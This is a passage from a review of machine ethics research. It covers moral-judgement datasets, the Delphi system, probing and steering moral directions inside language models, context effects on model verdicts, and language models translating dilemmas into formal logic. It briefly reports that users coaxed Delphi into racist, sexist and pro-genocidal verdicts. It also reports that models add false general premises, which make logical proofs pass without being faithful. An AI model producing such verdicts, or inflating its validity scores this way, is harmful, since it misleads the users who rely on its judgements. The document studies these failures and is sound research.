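| The action, norm, situation and intention | 90–93% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% |

The high accuracy in the last row is weak evidence for consequentialism. Accuracy stayed at 98 to 99 per cent when the consequence was the only addition to the action, but writers had usually given moral actions happy endings and immoral actions unhappy ones, so the model only had to recognise whether the ending was pleasant. The interrogation story and the lie to Mr Smith are exceptions. Such a classifier would probably label the lie moral because Mr Smith ends up healthy.

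Free text also allows mistakes that a fixed vocabulary would exclude. One norm requires people to keep their pets "on a leech", and a model generated an action for this story in which the owner puts his dog on a leech. These models are tiny by current standards, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Neither collection systematically records how a norm changes with the circumstances. *NormBank* (2023) was built for this. It uses a scheme called SCENE to arrange situational contexts in a hierarchy, and it stores norms in contrast sets, in which the behaviour stays the same while the conditions and the judgement change. An illustrative entry might look like this:

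```
behaviour: entering a patient's room without knocking
  person is a visitor               unacceptable
  person is a nurse                 acceptable
  smoke is coming from the room     expected
```

A default rule with exceptions could express the same thing, but a network trained on many such sets can also guess about conditions that nobody has listed. Human evaluators confirmed that models trained on *NormBank* could reliably make new inferences of this kind. *NormBank* has no data on how quickly its entries will go out of date as real norms change.

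### Delphi's verdicts

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues then combined *Social Chemistry 101* and *Moral Stories* with several other collections to form the Commonsense Norm Bank. They used it to train Delphi, a program that gives a short moral verdict on any act a user types in. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), they motivate the project by pointing out that millions of people already use chatbots and other AI systems to help them make decisions. Delphi takes in a sentence and produces a verdict without creating an intermediate record.

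Delphi handles context well in some cases. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of ignoring a phone call from one's boss. Delphi's verdict is "bad", and it stays the same when "during workdays" is added, but ignoring the call is justifiable "if I'm in a meeting". These verdicts resemble a default rule with an exception, although nobody wrote the rule or the exception.

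Delphi had more difficulty with unlawful acts. Its developers thought that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. The right answer is less obvious for running a red light in an emergency, or for stealing money to feed hungry children. Delphi's training settled such questions without anyone deciding them openly, one at a time, as a designer who writes exceptions by hand must do.

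The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi online in October 2021, and visitors soon found worse failures. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it was fairly easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and shortly afterwards users had to tick three boxes before they could ask anything. The same article tested how much a parent may spend on Christmas presents. Delphi rated $15 reasonable, $15,000 okay and $15 million okay, but $15 billion wasteful. These answers fit a rule that spending becomes wasteful somewhere above $15 million, but hardly anyone would set the limit there, and the program contains no such rule for anyone to find and change. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". That distinction could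 probably be defended, but Delphi gave no reason for it.

The 90 per cent figure in the magazine's headline is consistent with all this, because it measures how well the program matches human judgements on a set of test cases, while visitors to the website were free to look for cases where it did badly.

### Reports of opinion and moral claims

Critics also object to the project itself. In *A word on machine ethics*, a rebuttal to Delphi, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) would prefer machine ethics to concentrate on current and near-future uses of technology, with transparency, democratic values and clear accountability.

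Much of the dispute is about what a sentence like "It's wrong" means when Delphi produces it. The collections Delphi was trained on are descriptive. Forbes and colleagues say they aim to study what people judge to be right or wrong, not to prescribe it, and Emelin and colleagues state that their work should not serve as advice for human interactions. On a descriptive reading, Delphi's verdict is a prediction about what a group of mostly white American crowd workers would say, and it can be true even if the crowd workers are mistaken about ethics. The word "experiment" in the title of the journal report also fits this reading.

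But "It's wrong" has the form of a moral claim, and a user who has asked whether to do something will naturally take it as one. The prediction can also be accurate when the moral claim is false, as it would be if most annotators disapproved of something harmless. The disclaimer helps a little, but the verdict itself could make its source clearer. *Social Chemistry 101* has a field for how many people would agree, and a verdict such as "about half of these annotators would call this wrong" would be harder to mistake for an authoritative moral judgement.

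Delphi, GenEth and HERA all rely on human opinion, so it would be unfair to criticise Delphi for that alone. GenEth learned from people's judgements, and HERA's utilities come from whoever builds the model. In both, however, a user can find out who supplied each judgement and dispute it. Delphi combines very many judgements from people who may have had incompatible reasons, and no particular person vouches for the result.

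### Looking for the fields inside a language model

General-purpose language models learn mostly from ordinary text and need no collection of moral records. They can still answer moral questions, so they must represent something about the acts described in a text. As a model processes a text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. These numbers have no labels such as "agent" or "consequence", so researchers look for patterns in them, as Guarini did with the 24 hidden units of his small network.

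The usual tool is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the activations:

1. Collect texts with known labels, such as sentences that do or do not involve harm.
2. Run the language model on each text and save the activations at one layer as a vector *h*.
3. Find a vector of weights *w* and a number *b* for which σ(w · h + b) is close to 1 when the label applies and close to 0 when it does not. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
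4. Test the probe on texts that it has not seen.

Training the probe does not change the language model. If the probe succeeds, the activations for the two groups separate along the direction *w*. This shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. A probe might detect a patient's age in a story about treatment even if age made no difference to the model's answer.

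In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, the five in *Social Chemistry 101* plus liberty. The study used three small open models, OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and the other similar but neutral, and 32 of the pairs were used for training. In OLMo-2 1B, all six probes reached 100 per cent accuracy at some layer. Because there were so few test sentences, this shows only that the foundations are easy to detect.

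The angles between the six directions are more informative. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if it kept the foundations entirely separate. They averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammaticality, under the same procedure. The foundations therefore have distinct directions with something in common, which could be moral content or emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to have both. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the experiments do not separate the two.

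Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that the foundations fall into two groups, one about protecting individuals (care, fairness, liberty) and one about binding groups together (loyalty, authority, sanctity). The directions showed no sign of this grouping. However, there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

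A further experiment used 300 dilemmas, each setting two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony, so care conflicts with authority. If the model built its representation of this dilemma out of care and authority, the dilemma's direction should lie in the plane that those two directions span. On average, about 12 per cent of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4 per cent for planes spanned by unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that most of the remainder represents moral conflict itself. But the same paper attributes much of that remainder to style, since the dilemmas are short narratives and the other sentences are plain statements. The stylistic explanation seems at least as likely.

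### Probes for ethical theories

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for representations of whole ethical frameworks. They tested six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families. They used the ETHICS benchmark, which has separate sets of scenarios for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes reached 95 per cent accuracy on virtue and 84 per cent on utilitarianism.

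Xu and colleagues then tried each probe on the other sets. A probe trained on deontology got 67 per cent of the virtue scenarios right, while one trained on commonsense morality got 51 per cent on justice, about the same as guessing. They take this unevenness as evidence that the models do not represent ethics as a single scale from good to bad.

They also asked whether disagreement between two probes predicts wavering answers. If *p_d* and *p_u* are the probabilities from the deontological and utilitarian probes, the conflict score is:

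C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

The factor *c* measures a probe's confidence. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and the score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Xu and colleagues had each model answer high-conflict and low-conflict scenarios ten times. The answers varied more when the score was high, with correlations of 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B. Hard or ambiguous scenarios could cause both the conflict and the variation, and the study did not control for difficulty, so the correlations do not establish that conflict between duty and utility causes the variation.

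Two later checks in the same paper considerably weaken its main findings. When Xu and colleagues reworded scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones, so the probes were responding, at least in part, to how each set was phrased. In the second check, adding a probe's direction to a model's activations changed whether the model preferred the option labelled A or the one labelled B, but did not make its ethical answers more accurate.

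Xu and colleagues still regard the uneven transfer between sets as a robust observation, and argue that superficial cues would have transferred evenly. But the unevenness could come from how the test questions are written. Each of the five sets in ETHICS has its own format, and a probe that had learned the phrasing of one set would do well on sets with similar phrasing and badly on the others.

### Whether a model uses what a probe finds

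The intervention in that second check, called activation steering, is currently the main way to test whether a direction affects a model's output. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) got much stronger results from it in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other half were the same models after further training to follow instructions.

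They found each foundation's direction without a probe. They took the average activation for about 200 scenarios that violate, say, care, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios:

v = mean(h for care) − mean(h for the contrast)

The researchers tested the directions on natural language by measuring how far the activations for Reddit posts lay along each one. Posts that people had labelled with a foundation lay further along its direction in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, though in the weakest cases the separation was small even at the best layer for each. Since base models already had these directions, the distinctions must come from predicting text. Instruction training strengthened some distinctions and weakened others. The separation for care grew in Llama-3.1-8B, while the separation for all five foundations shrank in Qwen2.5-7B.

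For steering, Yu and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model answered a standard questionnaire about moral foundations:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should raise the model's score for that foundation and a negative α should lower it. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score changed almost linearly with α. They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector down into a small number of features that are easier to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features for care separated physical suffering from emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the ten features closest to a foundation's direction had a larger effect than steering with the direction itself.

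These results show that the directions can influence what a model writes about morality, but not quite that the model relies on them when it isn't being steered. Strong enough steering may produce an effect that the model's own activations never would, and the experimenters chose the layer where steering worked best. A better test would remove the direction while the model judges ordinary cases and check whether its verdicts change.

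Steering failed in one study and succeeded in the other, but the results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A questionnaire measures how much importance a model gives to values such as care or loyalty, so a model that writes more approvingly about care will score higher on care. Items in ETHICS have right answers, and emphasizing duty in general does not help a model judge whether a particular excuse is reasonable. The studies also derived their steering directions differently, and those in the ETHICS study seem to have captured the format of the questions.

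So only some of the fields have a counterpart inside language models. The moral foundations of *Social Chemistry 101* correspond to detectable directions, and steering along these changes the output. There is only weak evidence that models represent deontology and utilitarianism separately. None of these studies tests for representations of the agent, the act and its object, so they don't show how a model distinguishes the robot deceiving Mr Smith from Mr Smith deceiving the robot.

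### How context shifts a model's verdict

Researchers can also vary the story instead of the activations. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started with dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose. In one, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save its hostages. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which the researchers reviewed.

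| Variation | What changes | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | The text spells out the benefit of breaking the rule | "to prevent greater loss of life" | 269 |
| Emotional | The text describes the suffering vividly | "terrified screams" | 138 |
| Relational | The stranger becomes someone close | "your family" | 178 |

They gave 302 basic dilemmas and these variations to 22 models and collected 60 answers to each, using three ways of asking the question and both orders of the options. The shift is the share of answers that break the rule in the variation, minus the share in the basic version. If a model chooses to kill the gang's leader in 30 per cent of its answers to the basic version and 40 per cent when the hostages are family, the shift is 10 percentage points.

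In the basic versions, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all of them became more willing to break it in the variations, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Models that were initially stricter shifted just as much as the others, so a model that keeps to the rules in a standard test may still change its judgements easily when the case is varied.

People's judgements shift too. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Their willingness to break the rule rose by 12 points when the victim was someone close, by 11 when the text was emotional, and by 8 when it spelled out the benefit. Most models showed the opposite order, shifting most for the benefit. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65 per cent of the basic dilemmas and a small model called OpenHermes on only 35 per cent, but OpenHermes came closer to the human pattern of shifts for benefits and emotions. These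 comparisons are rough because they cover only 20 dilemmas.

The study had no control condition that added morally irrelevant details of the same length, so some of the shift may be a reaction to any extra text. All three variations also favour breaking the rule, so a model that simply followed the emphasis of its prompt would produce the same results as one that had weighed the new facts. The models tested, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest.

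Whether such sensitivity is a fault depends on the context and the model's job. It seems right for a verdict on the junkyard story to change if Mr Smith has asked to be tricked, but not because someone describes his stiff knees more movingly. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal assistant might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more, and they show that steering can adjust it. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting a direction for context cancelled the shifts and adding it enlarged them, but steering lowered scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 points. An instruction in the prompt sometimes worked as well, but wording that was reliable across dilemmas was hard to find.

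### Correcting a single judgement

A language model can respond to any case that a user can put into words, while HERA cannot judge the case of Mr Smith until someone has written four equations for it. Explicit records have different advantages.

| | Explicit record with a principle | Collection of annotated text | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Those in its vocabulary | Those that somebody has written down | Any that a user can describe |
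| Same case twice | Same verdict, once encoded | Annotators may disagree | Verdict may vary with wording, order and chance |
| Finding the reason for a verdict | Follow the rule or the calculation | Read the entry | Ask for a reason, or study the activations |
| Changing one verdict | Edit a field or a rule | Edit the entry and retrain | Change the prompt, or retrain |

Explicit records are less consistent than they seem, since two designers can encode the same lie differently and get different verdicts. But their disagreement is visible in the files, and they can argue about which entry should be −1. A language model can write a fluent reason for its verdict, but that reason may have played no part in producing the verdict.

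The formats differ most in how easily they can be corrected. Suppose the robot's maker wants it to stop telling the junkyard story but to go on playing along when Mr Smith, half joking, calls it his grandson. With default rules, this takes one more line. Adding one rule of thumb to a collection of 292,000 would probably have no noticeable effect on a network trained on it. Steering changes too much, because a vector affects every answer to which the moral concern it represents is relevant, and sometimes others. When Yu and colleagues steered models towards particular moral foundations, the models' answers about politics also shifted. The maker could put an instruction about junkyards in the prompt, but would then have to test whether the robot started telling Mr Smith about the scrapyard instead. Alternatively, the language model could fill in a formal record, and a program with rules that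 people can edit could give the verdict.

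## Filling in the fields from a description

If a language model filled in a formal record for another program to judge, it would take over a job that designers have mostly done by hand. Designers read a story and decide which acts were possible, what each would cause, and which results are good or bad. Errors at this stage are hard to spot because the program computes a verdict the same way from a poor record as from a good one.

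### A drone, a missile and a supply shed

In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) encoded a dilemma they had devised, then examined the model for their own opinions. A military drone has orders to destroy a launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before it does, a missile heads for a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can either block the missile or destroy the launcher. The record consists of four facts, each of which can take one of two opposite values.

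| Fact | At the start | If the drone blocks the missile | If it destroys the launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Safe | Safe | Harmed |
| Drone | Undamaged | Destroyed | Undamaged |
| Launcher | Working | Working | Destroyed |
| Factory | Undamaged | Threatened | Undamaged |

The utilitarian principle gives no verdict until the designers rank people against goods. If they rank every fact about people above every fact about goods, the principle says the drone should block the missile. The deontological principle permits both options because the designers labelled both as good. Double effect forbids blocking the missile because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians.

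Double effect can allow or forbid the drone to destroy the launcher, depending on how the program compares a set of harms with a set of benefits. Under one rule, every harm needs at least one benefit important enough to justify it. Saving the factory is important enough, so the attack is permissible. Under the other rule, every benefit must be important enough to justify at least one harm. The drone's survival does not justify harming civilians, so the attack is impermissible. The second rule is strange because adding a small benefit to an act can make it impermissible.

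Bonnemains and colleagues list the points where a designer's judgement enters such a model. The right-hand column gives their choices for the drone.

| Where judgement enters | Choice for the drone |
|---|---|
| Which facts to record, and how to choose, calibrate and interpret the sensors | Four facts, without the number of civilians |
| Which facts are good or bad | The drone's survival is good |
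| Which kinds of fact outrank others | People outrank goods, whatever the scale |
| Whether a decision is good, neutral or bad in itself | Both are good |
| Which consequences count, and for whom | Immediate ones, for the people and goods in the dilemma |
| Which harms are proportionate to which benefits | Harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory |
| How to compare sets of facts | Either of two rules |
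| How to turn an ethical theory into formulas | Their own interpretation |

Two of these choices conflict. By their definition, a harm is proportionate if it is less important than the benefit or close to it in importance. But people are supposed to outrank goods, so harm to civilians should matter more than a factory. The program does not detect the conflict because the ranking is part of the utilitarian principle, while proportionality is part of double effect.

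The claim that the drone's destruction saves the civilians was also entered by hand, and it would fail HERA's but-for test. A drone that survived the impact would still have stopped the missile, so its destruction is a side effect. Bonnemains and colleagues also have doubts about this verdict, and ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk. They defend formal models on the grounds that they show where the subjective choices are, and the drone example supports this.

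### From simplified English to a decision

A designer who knows the desired verdict can also adjust the encoding until the program produces it. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes an attempt to limit this freedom by giving a program, MoralDM, dilemmas written in English. MoralDM models how people decide, so its answer counts as correct if it matches what most participants in a psychological study chose.

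In one dilemma, a food convoy is on its way to a refugee camp during a famine. Redirecting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended to leave the convoy alone. MoralDM handles the case in five steps:

1. A person rewrites the story in simplified English, and a language system translates it into logical statements with some human help. It draws on a knowledge base of 1.2 million facts about everyday things.
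2. Rules check for a "sacred value", which people refuse to trade against anything else. Here it is not causing deaths.
3. The program adds up the utilities, which are 900 for redirecting the convoy and −900 for doing nothing, and classes them as close together or far apart. A sacred value makes it less sensitive to the difference.
4. If there is a sacred value and the utilities are close, the program chooses the option that respects the value. Otherwise it chooses the option with the higher utility.
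5. Meanwhile, an analogy module looks for solved dilemmas with a similar structure and copies their decisions. If the two methods disagree, the rules in step 4 prevail.

The translation does identify the agent, the act and its recipient. With the serial numbers removed, part of it reads:

```
(isa order Ordering-CommunicationAct)
(performedBy order you)
(recipientOfInfo order convoy)
```

The third step contains a mistake, at least in print. Two utilities A and B are close if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|), where k lies between 0 and 1. Dehghani and colleagues report that the sacred value raises k to 1, which makes the utilities close, so the program leaves the convoy alone. But the utilities are 900 and −900, which differ by 1,800, and the limit is 900 when k is 1. By the printed formula they are not close, and the program should redirect the convoy.

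In its first test, MoralDM matched the participants' choices in all 8 dilemmas. In a second test, it matched 11 of 12, while the rules alone matched 8 and the analogies alone matched 11. As the library of solved cases grew from one to seven, the analogy module gave more right answers and left fewer dilemmas undecided, but its share of wrong answers did not fall.

These results provide little evidence about translation, because the language system could not translate 8 of the 12 dilemmas in the second test, and Dehghani and colleagues encoded those by hand. Blass and Forbus (2015) also point out in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* that, apart from eight trolley-like cases, the right answer to the project's dilemmas was always to do nothing, so a program could do well by chance. If this applies to the 12 dilemmas, as seems likely, a program that always recommended inaction would have beaten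 MoralDM.

Blass and Forbus tested a successor on the eight trolley-like cases, which come in confusing pairs. In one pair, a bomb threatens nine restaurant guests. Someone can either throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest, or throw a guest onto the bomb. The formal versions of such a pair can differ only in whether the harm is a means of preventing the greater one. The translations still needed small corrections by hand, such as adding that the passengers die when a trolley hits a bus. Stories leave out most facts of this kind because readers already know them.

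### Language models that write the logic

Large language models can supply much of this unstated knowledge. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes Logic-Explainer, a system that combines a language model with a logical solver. It takes a sentence about a morally unacceptable act, such as "I crushed the frog", and tries to work out which moral norm the act violates and why.

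1. A parser labels the agent (I), the act (crushed) and the object of the act (the frog).
2. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, names a violated norm and writes an explanation in plain sentences.
3. The same model translates the explanation into Prolog, a programming language made of facts and if-then rules.
4. The solver tries to prove a violation from the rules. If it proves the one that the model named, the explanation counts as valid.
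5. If not, the system keeps the sentences that the proof used, and the model adds missing premises and reconsiders the norm. The cycle then repeats.

For the frog, the main rules are:

```
compression(X)   :- crush(X).
pushing_force(X) :- compression(X).
animal(X)        :- frog(X).
violate_care_physical(X,Y) :- physical_harm(X), animal(Y).
```

No rule links a pushing force to physical harm, so the solver compares the words and accepts the link because their similarity score, 0.823, exceeds the threshold of 0.5. This lets it handle different wording, but similar words need not have the same moral significance. If the language model wrote that hugging is a form of compression, the same rules would support a proof that hugging a dog violates the norm of care.

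Quan and colleagues tested the system on 166 easy and 145 hard sentences. The scores for naming the violated norm are F1 scores, which combine missed violations and false alarms on a scale up to 100.

| Measure | Before feedback | After three rounds | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations, easy | 40.4% | 65.1% | |
| Valid explanations, hard | 31.7% | 55.2% | |
| Naming the violated norm, easy | 52.8 | 57.6 | 85.1 |
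| Naming the violated norm, hard | 58.3 | 58.6 | 83.4 |

The feedback made many more explanations valid but hardly helped the system name the right norm. This is possible because validity only requires the solver and the language model to agree. When Quan and colleagues examined a sample of the invalid explanations, 82 per cent lacked a plausible premise, and the rest contained no argument that adding premises could make valid. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the gap between validity and correctness now matters more than the scores.

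In one example, the solver could not at first prove anything from the sentence "I left from the prison without checking out". The model then added that leaving without permission is disobedient and challenges the legitimacy of the justice system, and the solver found a proof that the act violates the norm of authority. But the speaker could be an escaped prisoner or a visitor who forgot to sign out. The model filled in a circumstance that the sentence left open, and the solver could not check that addition against the sentence.

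### Errors that a proof does not reveal

A later system, presented in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), addresses the translation itself. It applies the proof assistant Isabelle to everyday and scientific inferences rather than moral ones. The paper distinguishes several kinds of error, illustrated here with Mr Smith.

| Error | Illustration | Can the prover detect it? |
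|---|---|---|
| Syntax or variables | A bracket is missing, or a variable stands for both a person and an event | Usually |
| Contradiction | The premises imply both that he exercises and that he does not | Yes, if it manages to prove a falsehood from them |
| Implication | "If he exercises, he is healthy" becomes "if he is healthy, he exercises" | No |
| Quantifier | "Some patients believe the robot" becomes "all patients believe the robot" | No |

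With DeepSeek-V3, feedback raised the number of explanations the prover accepted as valid from 41 to 95 out of 100 on the easiest set of problems and from 7 to 73 on the hardest. GPT-4o ended with 56 valid explanations on the hardest set when the feedback identified the step that had failed, but with 17 when it showed only whether the proof had succeeded.

The prover can't find quantifier errors, so the system asks a language model to look for them. Without this check, DeepSeek-V3 reached 93 valid explanations on the middle set instead of 90, but people who inspected a sample of its translations found quantifier errors in 35 per cent, more than with the check. A false general rule can make a proof easier, because "all patients believe the robot" immediately implies that Mr Smith does. The number of successful proofs is therefore a poor measure of whether a translation is faithful.

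In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) varied the logic into which the model translates text. Their 103 cases cover several kinds of reasoning, and 47 of them are about ethics, mainly medical. The best combination, GPT-4o with standard deontic logic, produced valid explanations for 80 cases. First-order logic, which has no built-in operator for obligation, caused fewer syntax errors but produced fewer valid explanations overall. It did better than the deontic logics on common-sense cases but worse on ethical ones.

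In one case, a patient with a high fever is severely confused and refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The system has to justify the statement that you ought to treat the patient. It produced a valid explanation only with the logic of Carmo and Jones, because GPT-4o expressed each moral reason in that logic as a conditional obligation. In the other logics, GPT-4o stored "is a reason for" as a label with no logical connection to what anyone ought to do.

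To complete the proof, GPT-4o added a premise that the duty to promote well-being takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. This principle is reasonable, but it is exactly what a critic would dispute. MedEthEx would only have advised trying again to change the patient's mind. Farjami and colleagues gave the system the conclusion in advance and had it find premises that led there. A model asked to defend the opposite conclusion could add an equally convenient premise, and Isabelle would accept that proof too.

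The instructions to a model can also shape the record. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the model Gemma-4 31B extracts dilemmas from a text and encodes the facts and the two competing duties for Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of constraints can all be true together. The model's instructions are to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible, such as X for one and not-X for the other. Mr Smith's case doesn't naturally have this form. The robot has a duty to improve his health and a duty not to lie, and they conflict only because nothing but a lie gets him to exercise. A model that followed the instructions too closely might write "lie" and "do not lie", which would turn the duty to help him into a duty to deceive him. Z3 would confirm the conflict, but the record would no longer show that a better way of motivating him would remove the conflict.

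Some researchers still involve people in the translation. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) uses both Gemini-based agents and human annotators to translate language models' answers to moral questions into modal logic. It then compares pairs of answers about the same scenario to find contradictions. A mistranslation could make consistent answers look contradictory.

### Whether models notice what matters

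A record can include only what a person or system has noticed, however good the translation is. *MoReBench* (2025) tests what models notice, using moral dilemmas and checklists written by human experts. One model writes an analysis of a dilemma, and a second model marks each checklist item as met or not met. The 500 public dilemmas have about 23 items each, weighted by importance. Strong models typically scored between 60 and 75 per cent.

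In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that this underestimates the models, because an essay need not mention everything its author noticed. They asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done, and measured how much of the experts' checklists the models' checklists covered.

| Model | Covered by the model's checklist | Covered by its essay |
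|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The checklist is the better guide to how well a model could fill in a record, since both are lists of considerations. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is suspicious. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge for the task. The result may instead come from broad items, such as considering everyone affected, that match something on almost any expert's list. Scoring each checklist against an expert's list for a different dilemma would show how much of the coverage comes from such items.

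The models also listed considerations that the experts had left out. In 100 dilemmas chosen because the experts seemed to have the most unique items, 11 models produced 5,748 items missing from the experts' lists, and the experts produced 2,542 missing from the models'. Most of the difference comes from advice about how to reason, such as presenting both sides fairly or admitting uncertainty. For consequences, duties and roles, which a record of the case would have to contain, the totals are close, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the experts. GPT-5.4 had the largest surplus of any model, but it had also helped classify items as unique.

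Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44 per cent of expert items that it judged too specific, which raised the average essay score from 70.9 to 89.3. Some increase was inevitable, because a more general item is easier to satisfy. Zhu and Lazar reply that MoReBench's own instructions call for general items that most good answers would include. That is a fair defence of the models' essays, but a record needs the specific facts. An analysis of Mr Smith's case could satisfy "considers his autonomy" without mentioning that he had asked the robot to trick him, and that request might change the verdict.

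Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas, and acknowledge that a model may do well on them and still fail where it has to work out for itself what matters. They cite research in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Whoever writes a dilemma has already left out most of what is irrelevant, but a care robot would have to pick out Mr Smith's request from a month of conversation about his meals, his knees and the television.
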